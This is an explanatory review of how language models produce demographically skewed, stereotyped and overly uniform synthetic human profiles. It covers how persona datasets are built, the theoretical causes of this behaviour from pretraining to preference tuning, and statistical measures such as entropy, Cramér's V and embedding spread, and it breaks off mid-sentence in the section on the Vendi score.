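# Stereotyping and sameness in human profiles written by language models, and whether sampling from an attribute taxonomy reduces them

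## What generated profiles are and three ways they can misrepresent people

A generated profile is a description of one fictional person that a language model has written, in whole or in part. It can be a list of attributes, a short narrative, or both. Much of the literature calls it a persona, a word that product designers and marketers have used since the 2000s for invented customers. Here is a short made-up example:

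> Ruth Delaney is 61 and lives in Dayton, Ohio. She is divorced and has two adult children. She has a high school diploma and works as a dispatcher at a trucking company. She is organized and rather reserved. She repairs old radios, distrusts online banking, and drives to Lake Erie every August with her sister.

A census records things like age, place, schooling and job, but not details like the radios or the sister, which the model makes up in most generated profiles.

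Any single profile is hard to call wrong, since someone much like Ruth Delaney probably exists. The problem arises when researchers and companies generate thousands or millions of profiles and use the set to represent a population.

One such use is the simulated survey, in which a language model answers questions in the role of each profile. Researchers often call the group of simulated respondents a silicon sample. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) names political science, economics, marketing research and clinical psychology among the fields that such simulations might change. It also explains that people invent respondents because the large datasets on real people are fragmented, and nobody can reassemble the fragments into whole individuals.

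Product testing works in a similar way, except that the simulated person may also use a website or talk to a chatbot. *MatrAIx* (2026) offers 8.3 billion profile records for surveys and tests of chatbots, websites and apps. *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) presents a marketing corpus of 1,031,732 buyer profiles, with the search queries each buyer might type.

Developers also use profiles to vary the training data of other models. A model given the same request for a math problem a million times will repeat itself, but adding a different profile to each request makes the problems more varied. In *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on 1.07 million problems made this way. It scored 64.9% on a standard math benchmark, compared with 49.6% for an instruction-tuned model of the same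 size from the small model's developer. Finally, researchers use profiles to test models for bias. For the benchmark *ConsistencyAI* (2025), they queried several models on behalf of different profiles and compared the facts in the answers.

### How people make them

The simplest method is a free prompt, which asks a model to describe one person or a thousand and leaves every detail to the model. Models tend to give typical answers, so the thousand people come out alike. NVIDIA, a chipmaker that distributes a tool for avoiding this, warns in *Designing Nemotron-Personas* that a bare request for 10,000 customer queries yields variations "on the same handful of latent personas."

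Ge and colleagues instead built their collection, PersonaHub, from web pages. They gave a language model a text and asked who would be likely to read, write, like or dislike it. A page on superconductivity yields a particular kind of physicist, for example. This misses people who leave few traces on the web, so in a second step they asked the model who is close to each person already found. A nurse at a children's hospital leads to a sick child, and a shelter worker leads to a beggar. After six rounds of this second step and the removal of near-duplicates, they had 1,015,863,523 profiles, each a sentence or two long, of which they first released 200,000. They note that a billion is about 13% of the world's population, but no step in the procedure checks the shares of ages, countries or occupations against those of any real population.

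Those one-sentence profiles often serve as seeds for longer ones. In *OpenCharacter*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a model PersonaHub sentences and had it invent a name, age, gender, race, birthplace, appearance, life experience and personality for each. They released 20,000 of these characters along with 306,000 dialogues. They decided against drawing characters from sources like Wikipedia because the people there are mostly famous and would bias the collection. That concern is fair, but their own prompt lets the model choose race and gender whenever the seed sentence doesn't specify them.

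In Nemotron-Personas, NVIDIA's collection, a statistical model built from census tables, rather than a language model, chooses each person's demographics. It first draws a record with age, sex, place, education, marital status and occupation. A separate step draws five personality scores and turns each into a short description, such as "generally reserved." A language model then uses the whole record to write the person's cultural background, skills, career goals and hobbies, and a second call turns all of this into short portraits of the person at work, on vacation, in the kitchen and so on. NVIDIA instructs the model to avoid stereotypes at this stage. This matters because no table constrains hobbies and cultural background, where stereotypes would most easily appear.

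The US dataset in this collection has one million records, but NVIDIA advertises it as six million personas because each record contains six portraits. The Korean dataset also has one million records, with seven portraits each. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026), which analyzes the Korean data, counts records, the sensible unit for studying people. By August 2026 the collection had grown to ten regional datasets, according to *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), NVIDIA's report on the software behind it. In NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas* listing, they range from 100,000 records for Vietnam to three million for India.

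Filled templates are the oldest and plainest method. The experimenter writes a sentence with a gap, such as "Your race is ___," and fills it from a list. Longer templates read like a form, with a line for age, a line for ethnicity and a line for each personality trait. The values can come from real data. *PERSONA* (2024), a testbed for alignment research, starts from individual US census survey responses, adds further traits, has a language model complete a few fields, and then has GPT-4 remove combinations that look inconsistent. This filtering removed about 8.5% of them. Some were surely impossible people, but others may only have been unusual. *NeMo Data Designer* warns about this kind of filtering in general, since it can remove rare cases and skew a previously balanced set.

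A newer method picks the attributes themselves from a large taxonomy. *DeepPersona* (2025) proposes it as a way to fix what the paper calls "shallow and simplistic" profiles.

### Marginal and joint distributions

A claim that a set of profiles matches a population can refer to the marginal distributions or the joint distribution. The marginal distribution of an attribute is how often each of its values occurs, such as how many people are women. The joint distribution is how often combinations of values occur, such as how many people are both women and nurses. Suppose a town of 100 people has 50 women and 10 nurses, and 9 of the nurses are women. If a set of 100 profiles has 50 women and 10 nurses but only 5 of the nurses are women, it matches both marginal distributions but not the joint distribution.

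The Korean dataset has a similar problem. *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity* (Bae, 2026) compared it with official statistics and found that the share of women was correct to within a tenth of a percentage point, and that age and province were also close. But women make up about 29% of plant and machine operators in the dataset and under 10% in Korea, and about 40% of managers in the dataset and 19% in Korea. The data on military service is even less accurate. Korean men serve as conscripts, and Bae estimates that more than a quarter of men aged 19 to 22 are on active duty at any time. In the dataset, the figure for men aged 19 to 25 is 1.1%, lower than for men in their early thirties.

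A likely reason is that, according to NVIDIA's documentation, the pipeline treats sex, income, education and field of study as each affecting occupation independently, with no interactions. Where the pipeline drew on a table of combinations, those combinations are mostly accurate. Marital status by sex is within three points of the official figures, and first names match those popular in the relevant birth years. Some of the gaps also depend on how free-text job titles are sorted into official categories, although the figure for machine operators changes little when Bae sorts them differently. The tables do help, since NVIDIA reports that a language model working without them failed to reproduce even the age distribution.

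The Korean errors mostly go against stereotype. Sex predicts occupation less strongly in the dataset than in Korea, so a joint distribution can be badly wrong without the profiles being stereotyped in the usual sense.

### Three failures

Generated profiles can misrepresent people in three distinct ways. Demographic skew means that groups make up different shares of the profiles than of the population the profiles should represent. Stereotyping means that group membership predicts other attributes more strongly than it does among real people, or in ways that are false of them. Within-group homogeneity means that profiles of people in the same group vary less than real members of that group do.

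Any one of these can occur without the others. Imagine a town of 100 adults, 20 of them over 65, where three in ten people of any age garden and everyone's interests otherwise vary a good deal. Here are three sets of 100 profiles that someone might generate to represent it:

| | Over 65 | Gardeners over 65 | Gardeners 65 or under | Variety within each age group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The town | 20 | 6 of 20 | 24 of 80 | Wide |
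| Skewed set | 10 | 3 of 10 | 27 of 90 | As wide as in the town |
| Stereotyped set | 20 | 14 of 20 | 24 of 80 | As wide as in the town |
| Homogeneous set | 20 | 6 of 20 | 24 of 80 | Narrow: all gardeners grow tomatoes, all others watch the same detective series |

The skewed set has too few older people but describes them correctly. In the stereotyped set, age predicts gardening, though it does not in the town. The profiles of older people in that set are still as varied as before, because a 14 to 6 split has as much variety as a 6 to 14 split. In the homogeneous set, age predicts nothing, because young and old people are described in the same dull way.

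Real sets usually combine these failures. If all 20 of the older profiles gardened, that would be stereotyping and would also make them more alike. Distinguishing the failures is still useful because a remedy can fix one without fixing the others. For example, drawing ages from a census table would correct the skewed set but not the other two.

Whether a set of profiles counts as skewed also depends on what it is for. A set made up entirely of elderly people was suitable for APTO, a Japanese company that used profiles of elderly users from the Nemotron collection to probe a model for unsafe answers. After further safety training, the success rate of APTO's 100 attack prompts fell from 6% to 0%.

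*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026), a paper on the diversity of model output, divides these problems slightly differently. It treats bias in how models represent people as a drift toward sameness, which it splits into erasure and stereotyping. Erasure is an extreme form of demographic skew in which a group almost disappears from a model's writing, usually because the model defaults to the majority when a prompt is open-ended. Stereotyping covers the rigid pairing of identities with roles, and the paper's discussion of it includes evidence that text about minorities is more predictable and so flattens their stories. That predictability is closer to within-group homogeneity. For profiles, it helps to separate stereotyping from homogeneity, because a model could give a group's members the right mix of jobs and hobbies and still tell the same life story about all of them.

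### What researchers report about their profiles

Most published studies that use profiles give readers little information for checking whether those profiles misrepresent people. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 peer-reviewed papers from leading conferences on AI, language processing and human-computer interaction, published from 2023 to 2025. Two researchers coded each paper. Only 22 papers (35%) explicitly discussed in the main text whether their profiles were representative. The most common target population, in 27 papers, was an undifferentiated "general population," which makes representativeness hard to define.

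About half of the papers named no demographic attributes in the main text. Among those that did, gender appeared in 25, age in 19 and race or ethnicity in 17, while disability appeared in 5 and sexual orientation in 3. A third of the studies reused an existing dataset without changes, so flaws in a popular dataset can recur across papers. Fully constructed settings were used in 38 of the 63, for instance by telling the model that a person is politically liberal, which real users seldom do.

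These figures count what authors discussed, so a paper that never mentions representativeness could still have good profiles. The review also searched titles and abstracts only for the word "persona" and left out marketing and social science journals, where practices may differ. Even so, 35% is low for a method meant to stand in for people.

Batzner and colleagues propose a checklist with six headings. Authors should state:

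- the task and the setting in which someone would use the result (application)
- which people the profiles represent, and by which attributes (population)
- where the profiles came from and how the authors built them (data source)
- whether the profiles match the relevant population and the experiment resembles real use (ecological validity)
- whether others can get the code and the complete set of profiles (reproducibility)
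- what baselines and group comparisons they ran, and who funded and conducted the work (generalizability)

The fourth heading is the most relevant to the three failures, but it calls only for a discussion of representativeness and sets no standard for it. A table of marginal distributions could satisfy it without showing any of what Bae found.

### Who can be harmed

Dhingra distinguishes representational from allocational harms, following earlier fairness research. A representational harm falls on the people whom the text misdescribes or leaves out, even if no one acts on it. An allocational harm occurs when a distorted description influences a decision about who gets what.

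The second kind is easy to imagine with profiles. Ge and colleagues suggest that companies could use PersonaHub to predict how people will react to a new product, and governments to predict how the public will react to a new law. Suppose a city tests a change to its bus routes on simulated residents. If the set includes too few disabled people, the city will hear few of their objections. If it stereotypes them, the city will hear objections they do not have. If the disabled profiles are all alike, the city will hear the same complaint many times and may mistake it for consensus. The people who use the buses will not have seen the profiles and will have no way to correct them.

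This is an inference from how people propose to use the profiles, not from a recorded case of a bad decision. But the profiles already reach real systems as training data. *NeMo Data Designer* describes how NVIDIA used the US dataset in general chat and safety training data for one of its released models. It also cautions that generated records can create "a false sense of validity" when people treat them as observations of the real world.

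## Theoretical arguments for why models write typical people

Researchers have blamed most stages of a language model's training for the sameness of the people it generates. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, in a huge amount of text. In supervised fine-tuning it learns to imitate example answers, and in preference tuning it learns to produce answers that people rate highly. When someone asks for a profile, software draws one token at a time from the model's probabilities. Some of the proposed causes would make the members of a group too alike, while others would make the group's portrayal inaccurate however much its members varied.

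### The pretraining objective

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* that the way developers train models erases variation within groups. The usual loss function, cross-entropy, gives a model a better score the more probability it assigned to the text that came next. They reason that this rewards likely answers and gives little reward for keeping the full range of answers that members of a group might give, so differences among women, such as those between Black and White women, disappear. They expect newer models to have the same problem if they are trained the same way, but make no claim about other methods, such as pretraining with human feedback.

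A perfectly fitted model would reproduce the whole distribution of people in its training text, including the rare ones, so the loss function alone doesn't explain why models write typical people. Suppose 70% of the nurses in the training text are women, and a model writes a female nurse with probability q. Its average loss is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q), which is lowest, at 0.61, when q is exactly 0.7. A model that writes a woman 99% of the time has a loss of 1.39, because its loss on each male nurse in the data is so high.

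*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) proves a general version of this. It measures sameness by the probability that two independent answers to a prompt match, which is 0.58 for the nurses (0.7² + 0.3²). The theorem is that the model's match probability differs from the true one by at most the square root of the model's excess loss, meaning its loss above the lowest achievable. If the excess loss is 0.01, the two probabilities are within 0.1 of each other.

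So the argument needs a further premise about how real models fall short of a perfect fit. Limited data is one possible cause, but it can lead to errors in both directions. When Skobelev and colleagues trained 10,000 small models on each of two artificial languages, some models had too little variety and others too much. They also fine-tuned four existing chat models on answers to three large social surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the models gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as real people from the same demographic group, while the fourth was closer to the human level. After about 3,000 training examples, the median for every model on every survey was within 10% of the human level. Ordinary likelihood training restored the variety, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such training inherently destroys variety. Their measure can't detect stereotyping, though. If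 70% of nurses were women and 30% were men, a model that reversed those proportions would still produce matching answers as often as an accurate model.

Limited capacity may also push models toward typical people. Xie and Xie (2025), in *Variance reduction in output from generative AI*, argue that people vary endlessly while a model has a finite number of parameters, so it must lump similar people together and write people closer to the average. But lumping need not reduce variety. If a model can't tell rural nurses from urban ones, likelihood training will teach it a mixture of the two, which is as varied as both groups combined. It does lose the connection between where nurses live and their other traits.

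Xie and Xie illustrate their argument by asking ChatGPT to predict the 2004 incomes of 6,041 Americans in a long-running survey. When the prompt gave only age, race and gender, the predictions varied far less than the real incomes. They varied more when the prompt also included occupation and past earnings. This is weak evidence of a defect, since any good forecaster with so little information would name a figure near the average. But it suggests that profiles could become typical if a model treats a request for a person as a request for a best guess.

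Their other premise, about how software draws tokens, is more convincing. Many systems use a setting called temperature, which raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales them to sum to one. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities are squared, and a 70–30 split becomes roughly 84–16. Other common settings discard unlikely tokens. Temperatures below 1 and these other settings make output more typical even if the model is perfect, but they can't be the only cause of sameness, because Wang and colleagues used a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, and still found that models' answers varied less than people's.

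### Text written by outsiders

Wang and colleagues' second argument is that a model told to speak as a member of a group will tend to imitate what outsiders write about that group. Online text is seldom labelled with its author's race, gender or disability. Text that does name such an identity is often about the group, and its author may well be an outsider. They quote a GPT-4 answer about immigration, given in the role of a person with impaired vision. The answer dwells on not being able to see images of crowds at the border, which is a sighted person's idea of what blindness has to do with immigration.

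Fitting the training data better would not remove the stereotypes, because a model that reproduced its training text perfectly would also reproduce the outsiders' accounts. It would reproduce all the variety in those accounts too, so the argument explains stereotyping better than it explains sameness within a group.

This argument depends on outsiders writing a large share of the text that names a group, and on their writing about it differently from members. Wang and colleagues checked the second premise with human participants, but they don't report who wrote the text in any training corpus. Their comparison of models with people fits the argument for some groups, including non-binary people and people with impaired vision, but fits less well for others.

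They also had models speak in the first person, whereas most generated profiles are in the third. Someone else normally writes a third-person description, so an outsider's view is harder to recognize in it. The fair comparison is between a profile and how people in the group would describe themselves.

### Identities that go unmentioned

Writers also leave out identities that they treat as the norm. Linguists call the mentioned identity "marked" and the omitted one "unmarked." Wang and colleagues suggest that White people rarely remark on their own race for this reason, so text that mentions Whiteness may come disproportionately from people who aren't White.

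*Implicit Bias in LLMs*, a survey by Lin and Li (2025), reprints two generated stories that show how this might affect fictional people. In the story about an Asian woman, she is born in China, moves to the United States with her family, works hard and gets a job at a technology firm. The story about a White man introduces him as "an ordinary man" who wants to see the world. Her story starts by accounting for her race, whereas his doesn't use race to explain anything about him. The characters also differ in gender, and two stories can't show how often models write this way.

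A made-up example shows how the habit could distort a model's output. Of 1,000 stories about Asian American characters, 100 are about migration. Authors mention the character's ethnicity in 80 of those 100, because it matters to the plot, but in only 90 of the other 900. So 80 of the 170 stories that mention ethnicity, or 47%, are about migration. A model that learned from these stories what follows the words "Asian American" would write about migration nearly half the time, although only a tenth of the stories are about it. This could happen even if none of the authors were prejudiced or outsiders to the group.

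The same habit can produce demographic skew. If writers rarely state the majority's race, a prompt that doesn't mention race resembles text about the majority, which would help explain the defaults that Dhingra calls erasure. Markedness is still a hypothesis for explaining generated profiles, because Wang and colleagues did not test it separately. It also applies to the majority, since a prompt that specifies a White person is unusual, and White people were among the groups for whom the models in their study sounded most like outsiders.

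### Tuning on human preferences

Mode collapse is a model's tendency to return a few typical outputs far more often than their true frequency warrants. Many researchers attribute it to preference tuning. In the standard version, people rate or compare answers, and developers train a reward model to predict those judgments. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty that discourages large departures from the starting model.

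Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, locate the trouble in the ratings. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and easy to process, so raters may favor a conventional answer over an unusual one of equal quality. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias. In slightly simplified notation, they write the reward for an answer y to a prompt x as

r(x, y) = u(x, y) + α log p(y | x) + ε(x)

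Here u is the answer's true usefulness, p is the probability that the base model (the model before tuning) gives it, and ε is noise. The number α measures how much raters favor typical text. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible tuned model gives each answer a probability proportional to p(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Substituting the first formula gives

q(y | x) ∝ p(y | x)^γ · exp(u(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

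When several answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them. The tuned model then raises the base model's probabilities to the power γ and rescales them, as a lower temperature would. Profiles are a clear case, because a retired welder who sings in a choir is as good an answer as one who fishes. Whichever is somewhat more common in the base model becomes much more common after tuning.

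To estimate α, *Verbalized Sampling* uses 6,874 pairs of answers from a public dataset, each pair being two answers to the same prompt that raters had judged equally correct. The estimates are 0.57 and 0.65, depending on which of two base models is used to measure typicality, and both are clearly above zero. Equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clear answer may be more helpful and more predictable than a muddled one, so part of α could reflect the raters' good judgment. The size of the effect also depends on β. With α at 0.57, γ is about 2 if β is 0.57, but 6.7 if β is 0.1.

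Collapse is possible without any bias in the ratings. If α is zero, the same formula multiplies an answer's probability by exp(u/β), so with β at 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.2 over a rival multiplies the answer's odds against that rival by 7.4. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the optimal solution to the objective itself is often concentrated output. They say this happens in common settings, including a weak penalty and equal rewards for correct answers. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, also attribute collapse to the penalty term rather than the raters.

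### Evidence from each stage of tuning

Preference tuning can't be the whole explanation, because supervised fine-tuning often narrows output first. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, an open family of models whose developers released a copy after every training stage. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

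| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Variety remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7 | 93% |

The Think version learned from reasoning written by just two other models, while the examples for Instruct came from more sources. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that narrow training data is a large part of the problem. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the developers began the Instruct version from the already narrowed Think version. Still, it fits well with the survey experiment by Skobelev and colleagues. Supervised fine-tuning moves a model toward the variety of its examples, and examples written by two models vary less than examples written by thousands of people.

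On creative writing, the number of effectively different stories among the 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, even though a language model judge rated the tuned models' stories above the base model's more than 97% of the time. The vocabulary became more varied as the content became more alike. A set of profiles could likewise use varied wording to describe much the same lives, and reading a few good ones would not reveal this.

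In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found a similar pattern with simpler tasks. They asked models to pick among options with stated probabilities and measured what share of the probability was in the wrong place. In OLMo-2, an earlier model family from the same project, that share rose from 24% in the base model to 32% after supervised fine-tuning, 41% after preference tuning and 44% after reinforcement learning. It also rose from 20% to 45% in a Mistral model whose tuning reportedly involved no human feedback. Further pretraining without instructions did not cause a similar rise in a Qwen model. The base models weren't reliable either, failing two of the five tasks in each of the three families that Jang and colleagues compared.

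Some of the failures were extreme. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of calls. When told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A in all 200 calls, yet it could state the correct split when asked to describe it. Stating the split is partly just repeating the prompt, but Jang and colleagues also found that descriptions were more accurate than sampled answers on survey questions where the model had to supply the proportions itself.

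The chat format may also contribute. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the structural markers in chat prompts make open-ended answers more alike, even at a high temperature.

### How small biases compound

A slight preference for the typical affects whole profiles more than single attributes. Suppose a profile has five independent attributes, and each takes its typical value with probability 0.6. About 8% of people (0.6⁵) are then typical on all five. A temperature of 0.5 squares each attribute's probabilities and rescales them, as does typicality bias with α equal to β. The probability of each typical value rises from 0.6 to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 0.69. The share of people who are typical on all five doubles to about 16%, and the share who are atypical on all five falls from 1% to 0.3%.

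This calculation treats all atypical values as one alternative. If the remaining 0.4 is divided equally among four values, squaring the probabilities and renormalizing raises the typical value's probability to 0.9, and 59% of the profiles are then typical on all five attributes. Attributes like occupation and hobby have many uncommon values, so they should lose the most variety. Real attributes are also correlated, and a model that has just written one typical detail may be more likely to write another.

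Lee, Montgomery and Lai found that ChatGPT portrayed African, Asian and Hispanic Americans as more alike than White Americans. Lee and Jeon (2025) asked in *Homogeneity Bias as Differential Sampling Uncertainty in Language Models* whether models are more certain of each next token when they write about minorities. They showed models computer-generated faces of Black and White men and women, had them write 50-token stories, and recorded the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each position.

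In the January 2025 version of the paper, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3.2 were more certain when writing about Black people and women, but the pattern did not hold across the other two models. The differences were small. In one GPT-4 Turbo comparison, uncertainty was 1.04 bits per token for one group and 1.06 for the other. The gap did not widen as the stories went on. A constant gap of 0.02 bits per token adds up to one bit over 50 tokens, which only doubles the effective number of possible stories, already in the quadrillions.

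In some models, Lee and Jeon even found the opposite, that the next token was less certain when the story was about a marginalized group. They conclude that sameness in writing about minorities may have several causes. Dhingra's evidence that text about minorities is more predictable comes from this work, so it is weak evidence about language models in general.

### What each cause predicts about remedies

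Raising the temperature probably wouldn't be enough to stop tuned models from writing typical people, which suggests that low temperature isn't the main cause. On some of Jang and colleagues' tasks, GPT-4o favored one answer so heavily that a 70–30 split would have required a temperature near 17, but its interface allows at most 2. If the tuning data is the cause, fine-tuning on varied human text should work better, provided that enough text from the relevant population exists.

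If tuned models can describe a distribution but can't sample from it, the prompt should ask for the distribution. Verbalized sampling does this by requesting, for example, five answers with their probabilities. Zhang and colleagues report that it produces 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity in creative writing, although *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found it about as effective as asking for a list of all possible answers. Alternatively, ordinary software can draw the values from a table, leaving the model to write only the prose.

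Xie and Xie give a reason to expect sampling from an attribute taxonomy to make profiles more varied. The total variance of a model's output is the variance between the average outputs for different prompts, plus the average variance within each prompt. If a model writes nearly the same person each time it gets the same prompt, the second part is close to zero, and almost all the variety must come from differences between prompts. More detailed prompts should therefore make the profiles more varied. The profiles will match a population only if the details occur in the right combinations, and anything the prompts leave open will still tend toward the typical.

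None of this removes an outsider's view of a group, because a wider sample of text by outsiders still reflects how outsiders see the group. Correcting that view calls for writing by members of the group, or for prompts that avoid the group's label. Wang and colleagues suggest using a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of "Black man," because names appear alongside people's own writing more often than labels do.

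If stereotyping comes from which facts a model mentions, as markedness suggests, then using a taxonomy to select the same kinds of attributes for every group should reduce it. The White man's profile would include a birthplace and a family history, and the Asian woman's might include a hobby. But if the model still generates the value of each attribute, it could give her China as a birthplace every time.

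## How diversity, uniqueness and stereotyping are measured

A method for making profiles less typical can appear to work or fail depending on what researchers measure. Suppose a model writes profiles in which every Asian woman was born in China but each has a different hobby. Counting the distinct hobbies will show plenty of variety, while testing how well ethnicity predicts birthplace will show a severe stereotype. Papers also use the same name for different measures, so a reported gain in "coverage" or "diversity" is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers calculated it.

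### Counting the values of one attribute

Researchers can find demographic skew by counting how many profiles have each value of an attribute and comparing the shares with a census. To summarize an attribute's variety in one number, they often use Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of profiles with value i. If half of a set are women and half are men, the entropy of gender is 1 bit. With a 90–10 split it is 0.47 bits, and if everyone has the same gender it is zero. Ecologists turn entropy into an effective number, 2^H, which is the number of equally common values that would give the same entropy. If a set has ten occupations, but 91% of the people share one and 1% have each of the others, the effective number is 1.6.

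Entropy is highest when all values are equally common, which is rarely true of people. A set with as many 95-year-olds as 35-year-olds has more entropy than a realistic one. The entropy of single attributes also can't reveal stereotypes, because it doesn't measure which values occur together.

### Testing whether a group predicts an attribute

Here are two made-up sets of 100 profiles. Each has 50 women, 50 men, 50 nurses and 50 engineers.

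| | Women: nurses / engineers | Men: nurses / engineers | Entropy of gender | Entropy of occupation | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 30 / 20 | 20 / 30 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.2 |
| Second set | 50 / 0 | 0 / 50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1.0 |

The entropies are identical, but in the second set anyone who knows a person's gender also knows their job. Cramér's V measures this kind of association. It starts from the chi-squared statistic, which compares the number of people in each combination with the number one would expect if the attributes were unrelated:

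χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

V = √(χ² / (n × m))

Here n is the number of profiles, and m is one less than the number of categories in whichever attribute has fewer. In the example, m is 1 and the expected count for each combination is 25. In the first set, all four counts differ from 25 by 5, so χ² is 4 × 5²/25 = 4, and V is √(4/100) = 0.2. In the second set, all four differ by 25, so χ² is 100 and V is 1. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) uses V to audit profiles written by models, partly because V can be compared across attributes with different numbers of categories.

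Mutual information measures the same thing in bits:

I = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

The mutual information between gender and occupation is the average amount that a person's gender reveals about their occupation. It is 0.03 bits in the first set and 1 bit in the second.

Both statistics have limitations. V has no sign, so it is 1 whether all the women are nurses and all the men are engineers or the reverse. Chance can also produce a high V in a small set. If 100 profiles have two genders and 30 occupations, and gender and occupation are unrelated, chi-squared will still be about 29 on average, which corresponds to a V of 0.54. Wang and colleagues corrected for chance by using adjusted mutual information to find the political topics on which demographic groups differ most.

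Testing one pair of attributes at a time can also miss stereotypes about combinations. Suppose all the Black women and White men in a set of profiles are nurses and all the White women and Black men are engineers, with equal numbers in the four groups. Neither race nor gender predicts occupation by itself, so V is zero for both. If a researcher combines race and gender into a single attribute with four values, V is 1.

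V usually shouldn't be zero. Most nurses are women, so a set with no link between gender and nursing would be wrong in the same way as the Korean dataset that Bae examined. To show stereotyping, a researcher has to compare V with the same statistic for real people. *Necessary for What?* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for simulated survey respondents. It takes differences between groups in human answers and checks whether the models' answers reproduce, lack or reverse each one. For education, eleven models together reproduced 84% of the differences in people's circumstances but only 28% of those in their attitudes. These percentages cover only differences that exist among people, so they leave out any that the models made up, such as a link between age and gardening when people show no such link.

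Free text has no fixed categories, so researchers compare word use. If "gentle" makes up 40 of every 10,000 words in descriptions of women and 10 of every 10,000 in descriptions of men, its odds are about four times as high for women. Researchers rank words by the logarithm of this ratio, with a correction for rare words, to list each group's most distinctive words. The list can reveal stereotypes that nobody thought to look for. It will also include words that reflect true differences, such as "pregnant," so someone has to decide which words are stereotypes. It will miss a stereotype that the model phrases differently each time.

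### Distance from a human sample

Other measures compare profiles, or the survey answers a model gives when playing them, with data on real people. *DeepPersona* uses four such measures. Suppose real people's answers to a five-point question are evenly divided, and every simulated respondent answers 3.

- The mean difference is the gap between the two averages. Both are 3, so it is 0.
- The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the cumulative shares. Among real people 40% answer 1 or 2, compared with none of the simulated respondents, so it is 0.4.
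- The Wasserstein distance is how far the answers must move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. People who answered 1 or 5 must move two steps and those who answered 2 or 4 must move one, so it is 1.2.
- The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far each distribution is from a half-and-half mixture of the two, and averages the results. With logarithms to base 2 it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Here it is 0.61.

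The mean difference is the easiest of the four measures to understand, but it misses the problem completely. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Jensen-Shannon measures can miss how far apart the answers are. If all real people answer 1, both measures equal 1 whether the simulated respondents all answer 2 or all answer 5, while the Wasserstein distance is 1 in the first case and 4 in the second. But the Wasserstein distance depends on the length of the scale. The World Values Survey questions used to test DeepPersona have scales of three to ten points, so those with the longest scales could dominate an average unless the answers are rescaled first.

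A small Jensen-Shannon divergence can hide a large difference in percentages. *Modeling Event-Conditioned Emotional Expression Response with LLM Agents* (2026) reports a divergence of 0.008 between the gender distribution of its American profiles and that of the population, and calls this excellent agreement. Yet a set that is 60% women has a divergence of 0.007 from a population that is half women. Some software reports the square root of the divergence, and if 0.008 is such a square root, the gap is about one percentage point. Reporting the two percentages would have been clearer.

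Researchers usually apply these measures to one attribute or question at a time. Both sets in the nurse example therefore have a distance of zero on every attribute from a population that is half women and half nurses. *DeepPersona* defines diversity as a match between the marginal distributions of the profiles and those of real humans, so the set in which every woman is a nurse could count as fully diverse. *MetaPersona* (2026) tests the match in distributions and the match in relationships between variables separately.

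The results also depend on the human sample used for comparison. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* points out that a released dataset stays fixed while the population keeps changing, so the distance between them depends on the year of the official statistics. *DeepPersona* takes its human personality data from a website that offers free tests, and people who choose to take such tests are not a random sample of any country.

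When the data are survey answers, the distance also depends on the model that simulates the respondents, so a poor result may be caused by that model rather than the profiles.

### Spread of text embeddings

To compare whole descriptions, researchers convert each one into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers computed by a model so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, and the cosine distance is one minus the similarity. The mean pairwise cosine distance is the average of this distance over all pairs of texts. Another measure of diversity is the trace of the covariance matrix, which is the sum of the variances, across texts, of each number in the embedding.

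Wang and colleagues used both mean pairwise cosine distance and the trace of the embeddings' covariance matrix to test whether a model answering as a member of a group gives answers as varied as those of real members. If every embedding has length one, as those from many embedding models do, and the variance formula divides by n − 1, the two measures are exactly equal, so the second adds no evidence.

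The Vendi score extends the ecologists' effective number to texts that don't fall into categories. *The Vendi Score* (2022) defines it using a table K of the similarities between all n texts. One divides the table by n and finds its eigenvalues λᵢ, which describe how the variation divides among independent directions. The score is then

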